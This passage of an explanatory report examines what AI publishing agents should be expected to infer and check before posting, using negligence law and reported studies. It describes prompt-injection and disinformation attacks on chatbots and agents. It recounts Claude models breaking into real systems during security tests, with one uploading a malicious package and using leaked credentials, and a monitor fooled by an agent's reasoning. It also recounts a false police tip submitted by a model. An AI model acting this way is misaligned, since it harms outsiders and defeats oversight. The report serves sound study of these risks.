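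| Sometimes | Cite a page that supports the claim | 39 to 77% of the time for leading models, according to Onweller and colleagues |
| Sometimes | Keep a conclusion within its evidence | At least 22% of conclusions went too far for Singha Roy and colleagues |
| Rarely | Realise without being told that an old document no longer applies | GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers for Ahmed and colleagues |
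| Rarely | Hold back when the only source is a poor one | Models repeated it 37 to 100% of the time for Ahdritz and Kleiman |
| Rarely | Recognise reworded reports as a single source | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim for Metales and colleagues |

The table leaves out imitation accounts and old photos because the evidence needed to spot them is usually outside the item, so an agent can't do so reliably without a search.

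A standard can fairly require any agent to make the inferences that a model can make reliably without other tools. One such inference is noticing that a post names a former mayor, since the agent only has to compare two names it already has.

For everything else, the standard should require the operator to supply a tool or a rule. Software can search a page for a quotation, remove duplicate reports and reject links the agent never opened. A rule can prevent the agent from repeating an accusation whose only source is of unknown quality. Published tests show that models usually fail without this help, so it would be unfair to say that the model should have managed alone. The same tests make it harder for the operator to claim that the failure was unforeseeable. Anyone who lets an agent publish unchecked quotations also has the example of Ars Technica as a warning.

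## What an agent should infer about attempts to deceive it

The old post about the football club's treasurer is misleading, but nobody designed it to mislead. Suppose someone with a grudge writes a new post making the same accusation, gives it today's date and adds an instruction for AI agents to share it immediately. Repeating either post would do the treasurer the same harm. Ordinary checks are less likely to catch the new one, because its author has left out the old mayor's name and anything else that would reveal the deception.

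An item with no warning signs is weaker evidence when somebody has a reason to plant it. But a deceiver often has to include something an honest author would not, such as text addressed to software. An agent can look for that without working out anyone's motive. The Vinci press release was a deliberate hoax, and the French courts still faulted Bloomberg for missing its signs. Signs of manipulation are a reason to find another source, but they don't prove the claim false, because planted material can be true.

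### Four kinds of deception

The table sets out who could notice each kind. No court has divided the task this way.

| Deception | What one item can reveal | What takes many items | What only a platform or developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in content | Text that addresses an AI system or tells it to do something | The same instruction on unrelated pages | Who uploaded it, and how many other agents have met it |
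| Networks of sites written for models to absorb | Very little, because each article can look like ordinary news | Many obscure sites with a story that no established outlet carries | Which of the sites entered a model's training data, and how often the model cites them |
| Coordinated accounts that simulate agreement | Almost nothing | Similar wording, timing and creation dates | Shared logins, devices and payment details |
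| A user who lies about purpose or authority | A claim of authority that anyone could have typed, or a purpose that doesn't fit the request | Changing explanations, or a harmful task split into harmless parts | One person behind several accounts |

Security researchers call the first kind prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the pages it fetches as one sequence of text. A sensible rule is that an agent can use fetched text as information but should never follow instructions in it. The agent then doesn't have to decide whether "share this widely" came from a fraudster or a charity, because it ignores the request either way. It should be more suspicious of the whole page if the author hid the line from human readers.

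Sites in the second group don't need human readers, because a model may absorb their text in training or find it in a search. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) tested chatbots on stories from fake local newspapers created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their responses and cited the sites as authorities. An agent running a small town's news account would struggle to recognize such a site, because real local papers are often obscure too.

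If fifty accounts accuse the treasurer on the same evening, each post may look sincere, and only the platform can tell whether one person wrote them all. The agent isn't at fault for failing to detect a single author, but it would be if it reported that fifty residents had confirmed the accusation.

Developers are best placed to spot lying users. Anthropic (2026) labels the groups it catches abusing its Claude models and tracks them across cases, while a publishing agent usually sees only one conversation. Even a developer sees only part of the activity when an operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

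A fair standard would hold an agent responsible for knowing what is in the table's first column. Its operator should answer for much of the second, since a search tool or memory file can show many items together. It would be unreasonable to expect either to know what is in the last column unless the platform or developer had told them.

### How often chatbots repeat planted falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, runs the best-known audits. Its researchers put ten false claims to each chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards (Dataconomy, 2025). According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

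The doubling is less alarming than it sounds. Over the same year, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*, so the share of responses debunking the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to developers' decisions to let chatbots answer more prompts and search the web, which made them more useful for some questions and worse for others. A publishing agent can often stay silent, as the chatbots sometimes did in 2024, because nobody is waiting for it to repost a particular item the way a chatbot user waits for an answer.

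The scores for individual chatbots rest on small samples. The Decoder reports error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Google's Gemini, which is three wrong answers against five, out of 30 prompts each. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but they counted non-answers as failures.

Critics doubt that the audits reflect ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots about pro-Kremlin claims and found that about 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to sites linked to the Kremlin. They argue that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have written little on a question, and that this doesn't show that propagandists have manipulated the models. The two results are compatible, since two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts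 push the chatbot towards the false claim. But a publishing agent constantly encounters something like these leading prompts, because posts that make false claims also present them as true.

The critics' explanation isn't much comfort to the treasurer, either. Reliable sources have written very little about him, so a few planted pages could easily dominate a search for his name.

Newer results are mixed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at more than 28% in January. In August, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), from the American public radio network NPR, described a test run with NewsGuard's researchers, using 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but readers needed to be more cautious with some of the AI summaries above search results. An operator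 should therefore find out whether an agent's search tool returns the pages themselves or a generated summary of them.

### How often agents fall for fake sites and messages

Deception can lead an agent to act, not only to repeat something. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic reported 123 tests of a version of Claude that controls a web browser. Without new defences, hidden instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one case, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. The defences cut the rate to 11.2%. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different test.

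A 1% success rate for attacks is still a problem for an agent that reads strangers' posts all day. If it met 100 independent attacks, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The operator can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do, for example by letting it post but not read the operator's inbox, so that it has no private messages to leak.

Convincing surroundings can deceive an agent even without hidden instructions. For *Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio (2025) built a fake Walmart shop and asked Perplexity's Comet browser to buy a watch. In some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card details and paid, while in others it refused or asked the user to finish. This demonstration doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that one successful trial is weak evidence about the next.

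In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers, some business agents tried to manipulate agents that shopped on customers' behalf. When the manipulators used prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent them every payment, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity also swayed the two smaller models. Because these failures vary so much between models, an operator has good reason to test the specific model it uses before letting it publish.

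### False claims passed between agents

Publishing agents increasingly read what other agents write. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people were supposed only to watch, opened in January 2026. The security company Wiz, in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), found a database that anyone could open. It listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners. Outsiders could also use it to change existing posts, so a reader could not be sure that the named agent had written a post.

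In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Li used timing to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook was autonomous. An agent started by a scheduler tends to post at regular intervals, while a person's prompts break the pattern. Four accounts had written about 32% of the comments, and Li could not trace any of the famous viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. An agent reading one of those threads might have thought that many accounts agreed, and it could not have seen how few were involved without the timestamps.

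Agents have also gathered on sites that weren't built for them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using it to communicate during a research task. Neither Moltbook nor the wiki provides a measure of how often agents come to believe other agents' false claims. Reading other agents' notes doesn't always change what a model does. In a simulation that Anthropic described in September 2026, models could find a message board where other agents had explained how to attack Hugging Face. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

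The same assessment contains two examples of how one system's error can mislead another. During a security exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's website and found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com". CTF stands for "capture the flag", the kind of exercise it was doing. Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left them. An agent wondering whether the site was part of the exercise could easily have taken those accounts as confirmation.

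In the other example, a monitor (a second model that reviews an agent's work for danger) flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the agent insisted in its written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the actions and their results visible, the monitor flagged about 50%. A publishing agent that checks another agent's draft should look at the fetched pages before reading the other agent's explanation of why the story is sound.

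### When a real system looks like a test

An agent that is alert to fakes can also mistake something real for a fake. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during capture-the-flag tests. The instructions told each model to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected.

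| Model | What pointed to reality | How the model treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Bot protection on a sign-up page, a Stripe payment page, and outside computers installing its software | As parts of an elaborate simulation |
| An internal research model | Genuine security certificates and, later, a real company's name | As parts of a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised the company and stopped |
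| Claude Opus 4.7 | A live website with 433 users | As real, but included in the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that did not seem to belong to its challenge | As part of the exercise, apart from a few brief doubts |

The most worrying case was Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies that test new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to access that company's live database.

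To test whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. This is close to a direct measurement of "should have known", because it compares what the model did with what the same model was able to do. The comparison is imperfect because each fresh copy had an explicit question to answer and no task to finish.

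But noticing the evidence did not make the model more likely to stop. Anthropic replayed a moment shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that possibility 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead at about the same rate, roughly 45%. At another point, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. A careful person who saw a 5% chance that they were attacking strangers would stop and check.

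The internal research model's mistake was more excusable because some of its evidence did conflict. A well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model also tested its surroundings at length before reaching the wrong conclusion. Its decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks in the transcript, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

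An agent can correctly recognize that a company is real and still do harm. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it had permission because the site was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate at which Opus 4.7 interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

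Models that call a situation a test have sometimes behaved better and sometimes worse. In a 2025 experiment on simulated blackmail and leaks, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 used the supposed simulation as its excuse. A specification therefore shouldn't depend on the agent guessing correctly whether a situation is real. If an act would wrong an outsider in a real setting, the agent should not do it just because it has concluded that the setting is fake.

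### Who answers for a false premise

Anthropic traced the first three incidents to an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests. In its July report, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures because it thought Claude had attacked real targets believing they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is more forgiving of the models: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

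That is a fair description of how each incident began. An agent must be able to rely on its operator for basic facts, and it would be harsh to fault it for its first few steps under a false instruction. The description becomes less fair with each sign that the instruction is false. If a site manager wrongly tells a demolition crew that a building is empty, the manager is to blame for the mistake, but the crew should still stop work when they hear voices inside.

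The premise also can't explain every unauthorised action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

The operator still bears much of the responsibility. None of the four prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to end it did not work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic later gave the internal research model a working way to stop, the model abandoned the task in every replay within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. Anthropic also did not find the January incident with Opus 4.6 until August. CyberScoop quotes the company as approaching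 the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although the setup error was on its partner's end.

The operator should be responsible for everything that follows naturally from a false premise it supplied, including posts the agent would never have made without it. An operator who wrote "this is a test account with no readers" can't reasonably blame the agent for believing it. Once strangers start replying, the agent has reason to know that the account is live. Continuing to post as if it had no readers is a separate failure, and the developer may share responsibility for it if its own tests showed that the model dismisses such evidence. The injured person shouldn't lose their claim because the agent and its operator were both wrong.

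### The Philadelphia police tip

A month after Anthropic's September assessment, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious incidents, including several in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some were visa forms, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

The best-known case is closer to publishing than the break-ins were. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about real killings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a message that included "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area",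 although the page contained no description.

The police department's name, an actual street and a request for information about a particular death showed that the form was real. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had told the model the site was simulated, though the words "example tasks" might have implied that the results wouldn't matter. But the agent didn't need to settle whether the site was real. It had not seen anybody on that street, so its statement was false either way.

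The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A reasonable agent would have understood that a false witness statement can damage a murder investigation, so "destructive" arguably covered submitting one. Anthropic was also at fault, because anyone who sends an agent to random live pages should expect some of them to contain forms that people rely on. A rule against submitting any form would have prevented the tip.

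Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found that the message had been marked as spam and had never reached them. Neither the agent nor its operator can take credit for that luck.

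Existing law fits the case poorly. The tip named nobody, so nobody could sue for defamation. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none, but no person at Anthropic knew about the message when the model sent it. Under a "should have known" standard, a court would at least ask why a company running such a test did not read its logs for ten weeks.

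### Suspicion and honest users

Most people who deal with an agent are honest, so a standard that demands suspicion could make the agent unbearable to use. Suppose residents send the town account 1,000 requests a year and five are dishonest. A fairly good check catches four of those five but also flags 5% of the honest requests, or about 50. If the agent refused every flagged request, more than nine in ten refusals would insult honest residents.

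This is a strong argument against refusing or accusing people because of a warning sign, but a much weaker one against checking. If a warning sign only makes the agent check the council's website before announcing that a bridge has closed, the 50 honest residents each lose a few seconds, and the agent doesn't need to tell them it had doubts.

General distrust would not have prevented the incidents described above, either. Mythos 5 was in one sense extremely suspicious, since it dismissed real websites as fakes, but it did not doubt the conclusion that let it continue. A specification should therefore require more evidence for a belief that removes an obstacle, such as "this isn't real" or "they must have given permission", than for one that would make the agent stop.

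How much trust is reasonable depends mostly on who would be harmed by a mistake. If a user says she is a nurse and asks for a leaflet on burns to be put into plain language, the agent should take her word for it, because it matters little whether she is one. An agent shouldn't distrust someone just because of poor spelling, a new account or a wish to stay anonymous. People who have witnessed wrongdoing often have good reasons not to give their names, and an agent can pass their information to a human without publishing it.

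An agent should stop giving the benefit of the doubt when accepting a claim would lead it to do something to a third party that it otherwise wouldn't do. Suppose someone claiming to be the operator's new assistant asks for a post about the treasurer's arrest. The assistant may well exist, but the agent should confirm the request through a channel the operator has already set up, and it should still check the arrest. If an operator says an account is a test, the agent can take their word for it when drafting posts and sorting notices. Before publishing an accusation there, it should check the account's public page to see how many people follow it.

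## How much checking to require before publication

A town account that investigated every bake sale notice would publish very little, but if it never checked anything, it would eventually cause someone serious harm. American negligence law has a well-known test for choosing a level of care between these extremes, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent.

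The test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier after men from a tug failed to secure it properly. It hit a tanker, sprang a leak and sank with its cargo. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. To decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame, Hand weighed the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

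Hand put no numbers into his formula. He held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, but added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. No court is known to have used these factors to decide how much an AI agent should have checked, so this report applies them to a repost by analogy.

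### Applying the formula to a post

Checks miss some errors, so the formula needs a fourth term. An agent should check an item if:

cost of checking < probability of falsity × harm × chance that the check catches the falsehood

Hand's ruling already implies the last term. He blamed the attendant's absence for the sinking, because the attendant would have seen the leak and called for help, but not for the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored him. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives a numerical version. If a $40 precaution halves a 10% chance of losing $1,000, a court should compare the $40 with the $50 reduction in expected loss, not with the whole $100.

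The *probability of falsity* starts from how often similar items turn out to be false, and clues in the item then raise or lower it. An operator can estimate both the starting rate and the weight of each clue from an archive of checked items. If half the false items had no date but only a tenth of the true ones did, a missing date is five times as likely in a false item as in a true one. The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these estimates. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checking system for agents that rely on stored memories, which uses stated confidence as only one input because models tend to be overconfident.

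*Harm* means the harm to other people if the item is false, regardless of who ends up paying for it. An agent can't estimate the value of each reputation case by case, but it can look up a figure the operator has set for that kind of claim, such as an opening time or an accusation of crime against a named person, and adjust it for the size of the audience.

An operator can estimate the *chance that the check catches the falsehood* by running the check on items known to be false and counting how many it exposes. Only catches that change what the agent does should count. Wang and colleagues point out that a check has no value if it can't change the decision, however much uncertainty it removes. For example, searching for the treasurer's name is useless if the agent will repost the accusation whatever it finds.

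The *cost of checking* includes search fees, people's time, the delay, and any true items that the check wrongly stops.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of items like this one are false, so the odds of falsity are 2 to 98. The post contains two independent clues, one five times as likely to appear when an item is false as when it is true, and the other four times as likely. Together they multiply the odds by 20, to 40 to 98, so the probability that the item is false is 40 ÷ 138, or about 29%.

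A false post would do $5,000 of harm. A check would catch 80% of errors and cost $200, including the delay. Without the clues, the post has a 2% chance of being false, so checking is worth 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.8 = $80 and the agent can reasonably skip it. With both clues, checking is worth about $1,160, so the agent should check. Checking is worth more than it costs when the chance of a false post is above 5%, and either clue alone would raise it past that level.

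| Situation | Probability of falsity | Harm | Value of a $200 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clues | 2% | $5,000 | $80 |
| Two independent clues | 29% | $5,000 | $1,160 |
| Two clues, but the weaker one adds nothing | 9% | $5,000 | $370 |
| No clues, audience a thousand times larger | 2% | $5 million | $80,000 |
| No clues, post cannot be recalled | 2% | $20,000 | $320 |

Clues are often not independent. A missing date and an old mayor's name may both appear because the post is old, and multiplying their ratios then counts its age twice. In the extreme case, the second clue adds nothing and the probability that the item is false is only 9%, which still justifies a check here. But if the harm were $2,000, the check would be worth about $460 if the clues were independent and $150 if the second added nothing, so the decision to check would depend on which was assumed. It is safer to measure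 how much more likely the two clues are to appear together in false items.

The fourth row assumes that harm grows in proportion to the audience. It may grow more slowly, because the treasurer can lose his job only once, but it has to grow only two and a half times before checking every unflagged accusation is worth $200. Nobody is harmed by waiting for a six-year-old accusation, but delaying useful news can cost more when the audience is larger. If nearly all of the $200 came from making 4,000 people wait for such news, making 4 million wait would cost almost $200,000, and an unflagged item would again not be worth checking.

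The $5,000 estimate also depends on the operator being able to delete and correct the post before most of the damage is done. The operator can't delete an emailed newsletter from people's inboxes. If that raises the harm to $20,000, even an item with no clues deserves a check.

Even in fast markets, where publishers have the best argument against delay, the public loses much less from it than the trillions of dollars in price movements suggest. When an account holds the tariff headline for two minutes to read the interview transcript, its followers mostly lose a head start over other traders, who would have lost what the followers gained. A check of a few minutes is therefore easy to justify, but one that takes a day is not. Delaying a flood warning does far more harm, because people could drown while the agent looks for a second source.

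The formula also shows when to stop checking. If the check finds nothing wrong with the item in the example, the probability that the item is false falls from 29% to about 7.5%. A second check of equal quality would then be worth $300, and a third only about $64. But the second check has to use a different method, such as asking the court, because repeating the same search would mostly miss the same errors.

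### Choosing a response

Hand's formula compares checking with publishing unchecked, but an agent can also decline to publish. With both clues present, checking the post and publishing it if the check finds nothing is better than declining only if a true version would be worth more than about $690 to the town, because the check costs $200 and the errors it misses do another $290 of expected harm. Old news about the treasurer is worth far less than that, so the agent should not repost it, and it doesn't need to search for his name to decide this.

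Wang and colleagues prove a more general version. As the potential mistake becomes more serious, the best decision can change from acting, to checking, to declining without a check, because even a good result from an imperfect check eventually leaves too much risk. They tested their system on 640 simulated tasks, three times each. A policy of checking everything still approved harmful actions in about 24% of cases, presumably because some facts could not be verified and some checks were wrong. Their system approved no harmful actions and spent less on checks, but it let only 44% of actions proceed, and the rate on a broader measure of harm was still 7%.

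| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The remaining risk is small compared with the value of the news | A road closure on the council's own website |
| Publish with attribution and stated doubt | Readers need the information now and can use it even if it is unconfirmed | A resident's report of a flooded road |
| Hold | An answer is coming soon and waiting costs little | The brickworks rumour, an hour before the company's announcement |
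| Ask a person | Somebody has a fact or a judgement that the agent lacks | A witness's accusation against a councillor |
| Decline | The item isn't worth a check, or too much doubt would remain after one | The old charge against the treasurer |

Attribution reduces actual harm when it changes what readers do. A driver who reads "one resident says Mill Lane is flooded, not confirmed" can easily take another road. Attribution helps much less with an accusation of theft, which people may remember long after they forget who made it. In the worked example, checking would still be worth about $810 even if the stated doubt cut the harm from $5,000 to $3,500, so a caveat is no substitute for checking.

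Attribution offers even less protection in law. Adding "reportedly" is normally no defence to defamation, and European market-abuse law also covers rumours, although a headline clearly marked "unconfirmed" is less likely to mislead investors. If the subject is an American public figure, stating doubt could even hurt the operator, because a claimant might quote it as proof that the publisher seriously doubted the claim. The operator would answer that a dishonest publisher would have hidden its doubts.

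Asking a person is worthwhile only if that person can help. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated how much an answer would improve their decision and subtracted the burden of the question. Across games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions. But in most of those tasks, the person asked knew the answer. The operator of the town account probably doesn't know whether prosecutors dropped the charge, so the agent would do better to ask the court or the treasurer.

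Human approval also becomes less reliable as the number of posts grows. An operator who is sent 500 posts a day to approve will not properly judge each one. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, warns that a reviewer with ordinary cognitive limits can become a "liability sponge" for faults in the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly describes a person whom the law requires to use a tool and then holds responsible for the outcome.

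An agent has to follow whatever checking rule is set, but *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents often act despite being able to identify the risk. The paper proposes having a second copy of the model review each action before the agent carries it out. In one example, the reviewer flagged the date range of some financial data. When it was also given a general description of the situation, it identified a larger problem, that the agent was about to send sensitive data without the user's consent. For a publishing agent, a general description such as "reposting an undated accusation about a private person" may similarly be easier to judge than the post itself.

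### Correcting after a complaint

The same calculation applies after publication, except that a complaint raises the probability that the post is false, and delay no longer counts against checking because readers already have the post. If a detailed complaint is ten times as likely when a post is false as when it is true, it would raise the probability of falsity for a post with no other clues from 2% to 17%. Even if half the harm has already happened, a check is then worth about $340 and may cost only a few cents.

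A specification should require a correction even when the law doesn't. The agent should mark the post as disputed while it checks the claim. If the claim is false, the agent should tell its followers and any accounts that reposted it. If the check is inconclusive, the mark should stay until a person decides.

The agent must check its post against a source outside itself. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court sanctioned the lawyers for filing the fake cases and for continuing to defend them after others questioned whether they existed. In such a case, Yao would examine the records for signs that the lawyers had asked the model to verify its own citations. An agent would make the same mistake if it answered the treasurer's complaint about a post by asking the model that wrote it whether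 it was accurate.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes judging an agent by its design rather than by a calculation for each act. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together: each person's plan has to fit with the other's, and both have to know what they are doing. Yao doesn't think that software really shares plans with anyone, but users behave as if it did. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent Standard", a developer takes reasonable care by building in four safeguards:

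- *Verification gates* make the agent describe a high-risk act and get confirmation first. High-risk acts are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
- *Epistemic transparency* means showing sources and uncertainty whenever someone might rely on the agent's advice.
- *Runtime grounding* means checking during a long task that the agent is still doing what the user wanted, and can include verifying sources before it states facts.
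- *Forensic logging* preserves tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals.

One of Yao's cases shows where permission gates work best. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. If the agent had asked him first, he would have refused, because he knew he couldn't pay. Yao notes that coding agents already ask permission before risky technical steps, and wants similar gates before an agent publishes factual claims.

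An approval step would probably have prevented the attack on Scott Shambaugh only if MJ Rathbun's operator had read the draft, and this operator had told the agent not to ask. Yao anticipates such waivers. A user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode can bear more of the fault, but general permission to send replies doesn't cover inventing defamatory claims. The design would still be defective unless it had narrower permissions, specific warnings or a fresh check at that point.

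The standard and the formula can disagree because a gate responds to the type of act. It requires the same confirmation for an accusation copied from a court's website as for one from an anonymous account, while the formula would treat them very differently. A gate also confirms only that the operator approves of a post, not that the post is true. But an auditor can see whether a gate exists, while an operator who dislikes checking can choose low figures for probability and harm in the formula. Yao argues that courts could hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled them, which would discourage some of this. Yao also admits that users may get used to gates and click through them.

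The two work better together. The operator can use the formula in advance to decide which posts should trigger a gate, publish the resulting rules, and log the clues the agent found in each item. For the town account, the rules might require a search for every accusation against a named person, and human review of any accusation with an unresolved clue. With about one accusation a day, the operator would have time to do the reviews.

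Dividing the work between developer and operator creates another problem. In Feldman and Kim's example, one party can spend $40 to halve a $100 expected loss, and another can spend $60 to eliminate it. Once the first party has spent the $40, the second is no longer negligent for refusing to spend $60 to save the remaining $50, even though its precaution alone would have been the cheapest solution. An operator's crude search could likewise excuse a developer from building a better one. A specification can avoid this by assigning each check to whoever can do it best.

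### Putting a price on reputation

Nobody knows how much it harms a man when 4,000 neighbours read that he stole from a children's football club. Hand himself became sceptical of calculations like these. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (2d Cir. 1949), a case about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that attempts to quantify the factors are "illusory" and useful, if at all, only for directing attention to the factor that might decide a case.

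An agent often needs to know only whether the harm exceeds a threshold. With both clues present, a $200 check is worthwhile if the harm is more than about $860. Someone who can't say whether the treasurer's reputation is worth $5,000 or $50,000 can still be confident that a false accusation of theft does more than $860 of harm. Mukherjee and Chang add that a court could take figures for probability and loss from a system's own risk assessments, although these are only as reliable as the data behind them.

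A more serious problem is that a formula based on lost income would protect a surgeon better than a cleaner, because the surgeon would lose more income if a false post led to the loss of their job. Operators should set the harm figure by the kind of accusation and ignore the accused person's earnings.

### When checking costs almost nothing

If a search costs five cents, the formula requires one before almost any accusation, with or without clues. Critics can fairly say that this makes nearly every omission negligent. The law is already moving in this direction for some professions. Frank and Costa report in *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (2026) that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, stated in July 2026 that a professional can fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the lack of adequate automated systems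 was itself the breach in enforcement against the bank Westpac and the casino company Crown.

This result seems right for a first search before an accusation. That doesn't mean the agent must run a hundred more, because each search catches less than the last. Checks can also block true items, however cheap computing becomes. Suppose a free check wrongly stops 5% of true items, each worth $2,000 to the public. Using it to block unflagged posts would, on average, lose $98 of true news per item checked to prevent $80 of harm. If such a check flags an item, the agent should look further rather than decline to publish. An injured person would normally also have to prove that the missing check would have exposed the error, just as Hand separated the sinking from the collision.

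### True statements that nobody publishes

Liability can also deter publishers from making true statements, because they can be sued for their errors but receive only part of the benefit of being right. If the town account exposes a corrupt contractor, the whole town benefits, but the operator gains only a few followers. The operator may well tell the agent to avoid accusations altogether rather than risk a lawsuit.

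In *Optimal Liability for Libel*, Bar-Gill and Hamdani (2002) treat checking and publishing as separate decisions. They show that weaker liability, the usual remedy, solves only half of this problem, because publishers are too cautious about publishing but also spend too little on checking. In their example, a newspaper gets a tip about a politician that is 70% likely to be true. A $10,000 investigation has a 60% chance of producing an informative report, and a $20,000 investigation has an 80% chance. The $20,000 investigation is worth it for society if the true story would bring more than $238,095 in public benefit, but the newspaper can't collect that benefit from its readers.

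They prove that no single level of damages for false stories can lead publishers to decide correctly both whether to check a story and whether to publish it. Where checking is worthwhile, they would set damages equal to the public benefit of a true story, because a fine for publishing a false story gives the same incentive to check as a reward for publishing a true one. This rule is elegant but hard to apply, because a court would have to price the value of news, which is no easier than pricing a reputation. The distinction between checking and publishing is more useful, because a publisher that is liable for failing to check, rather than for being wrong, can publish a checked accusation with much less fear.

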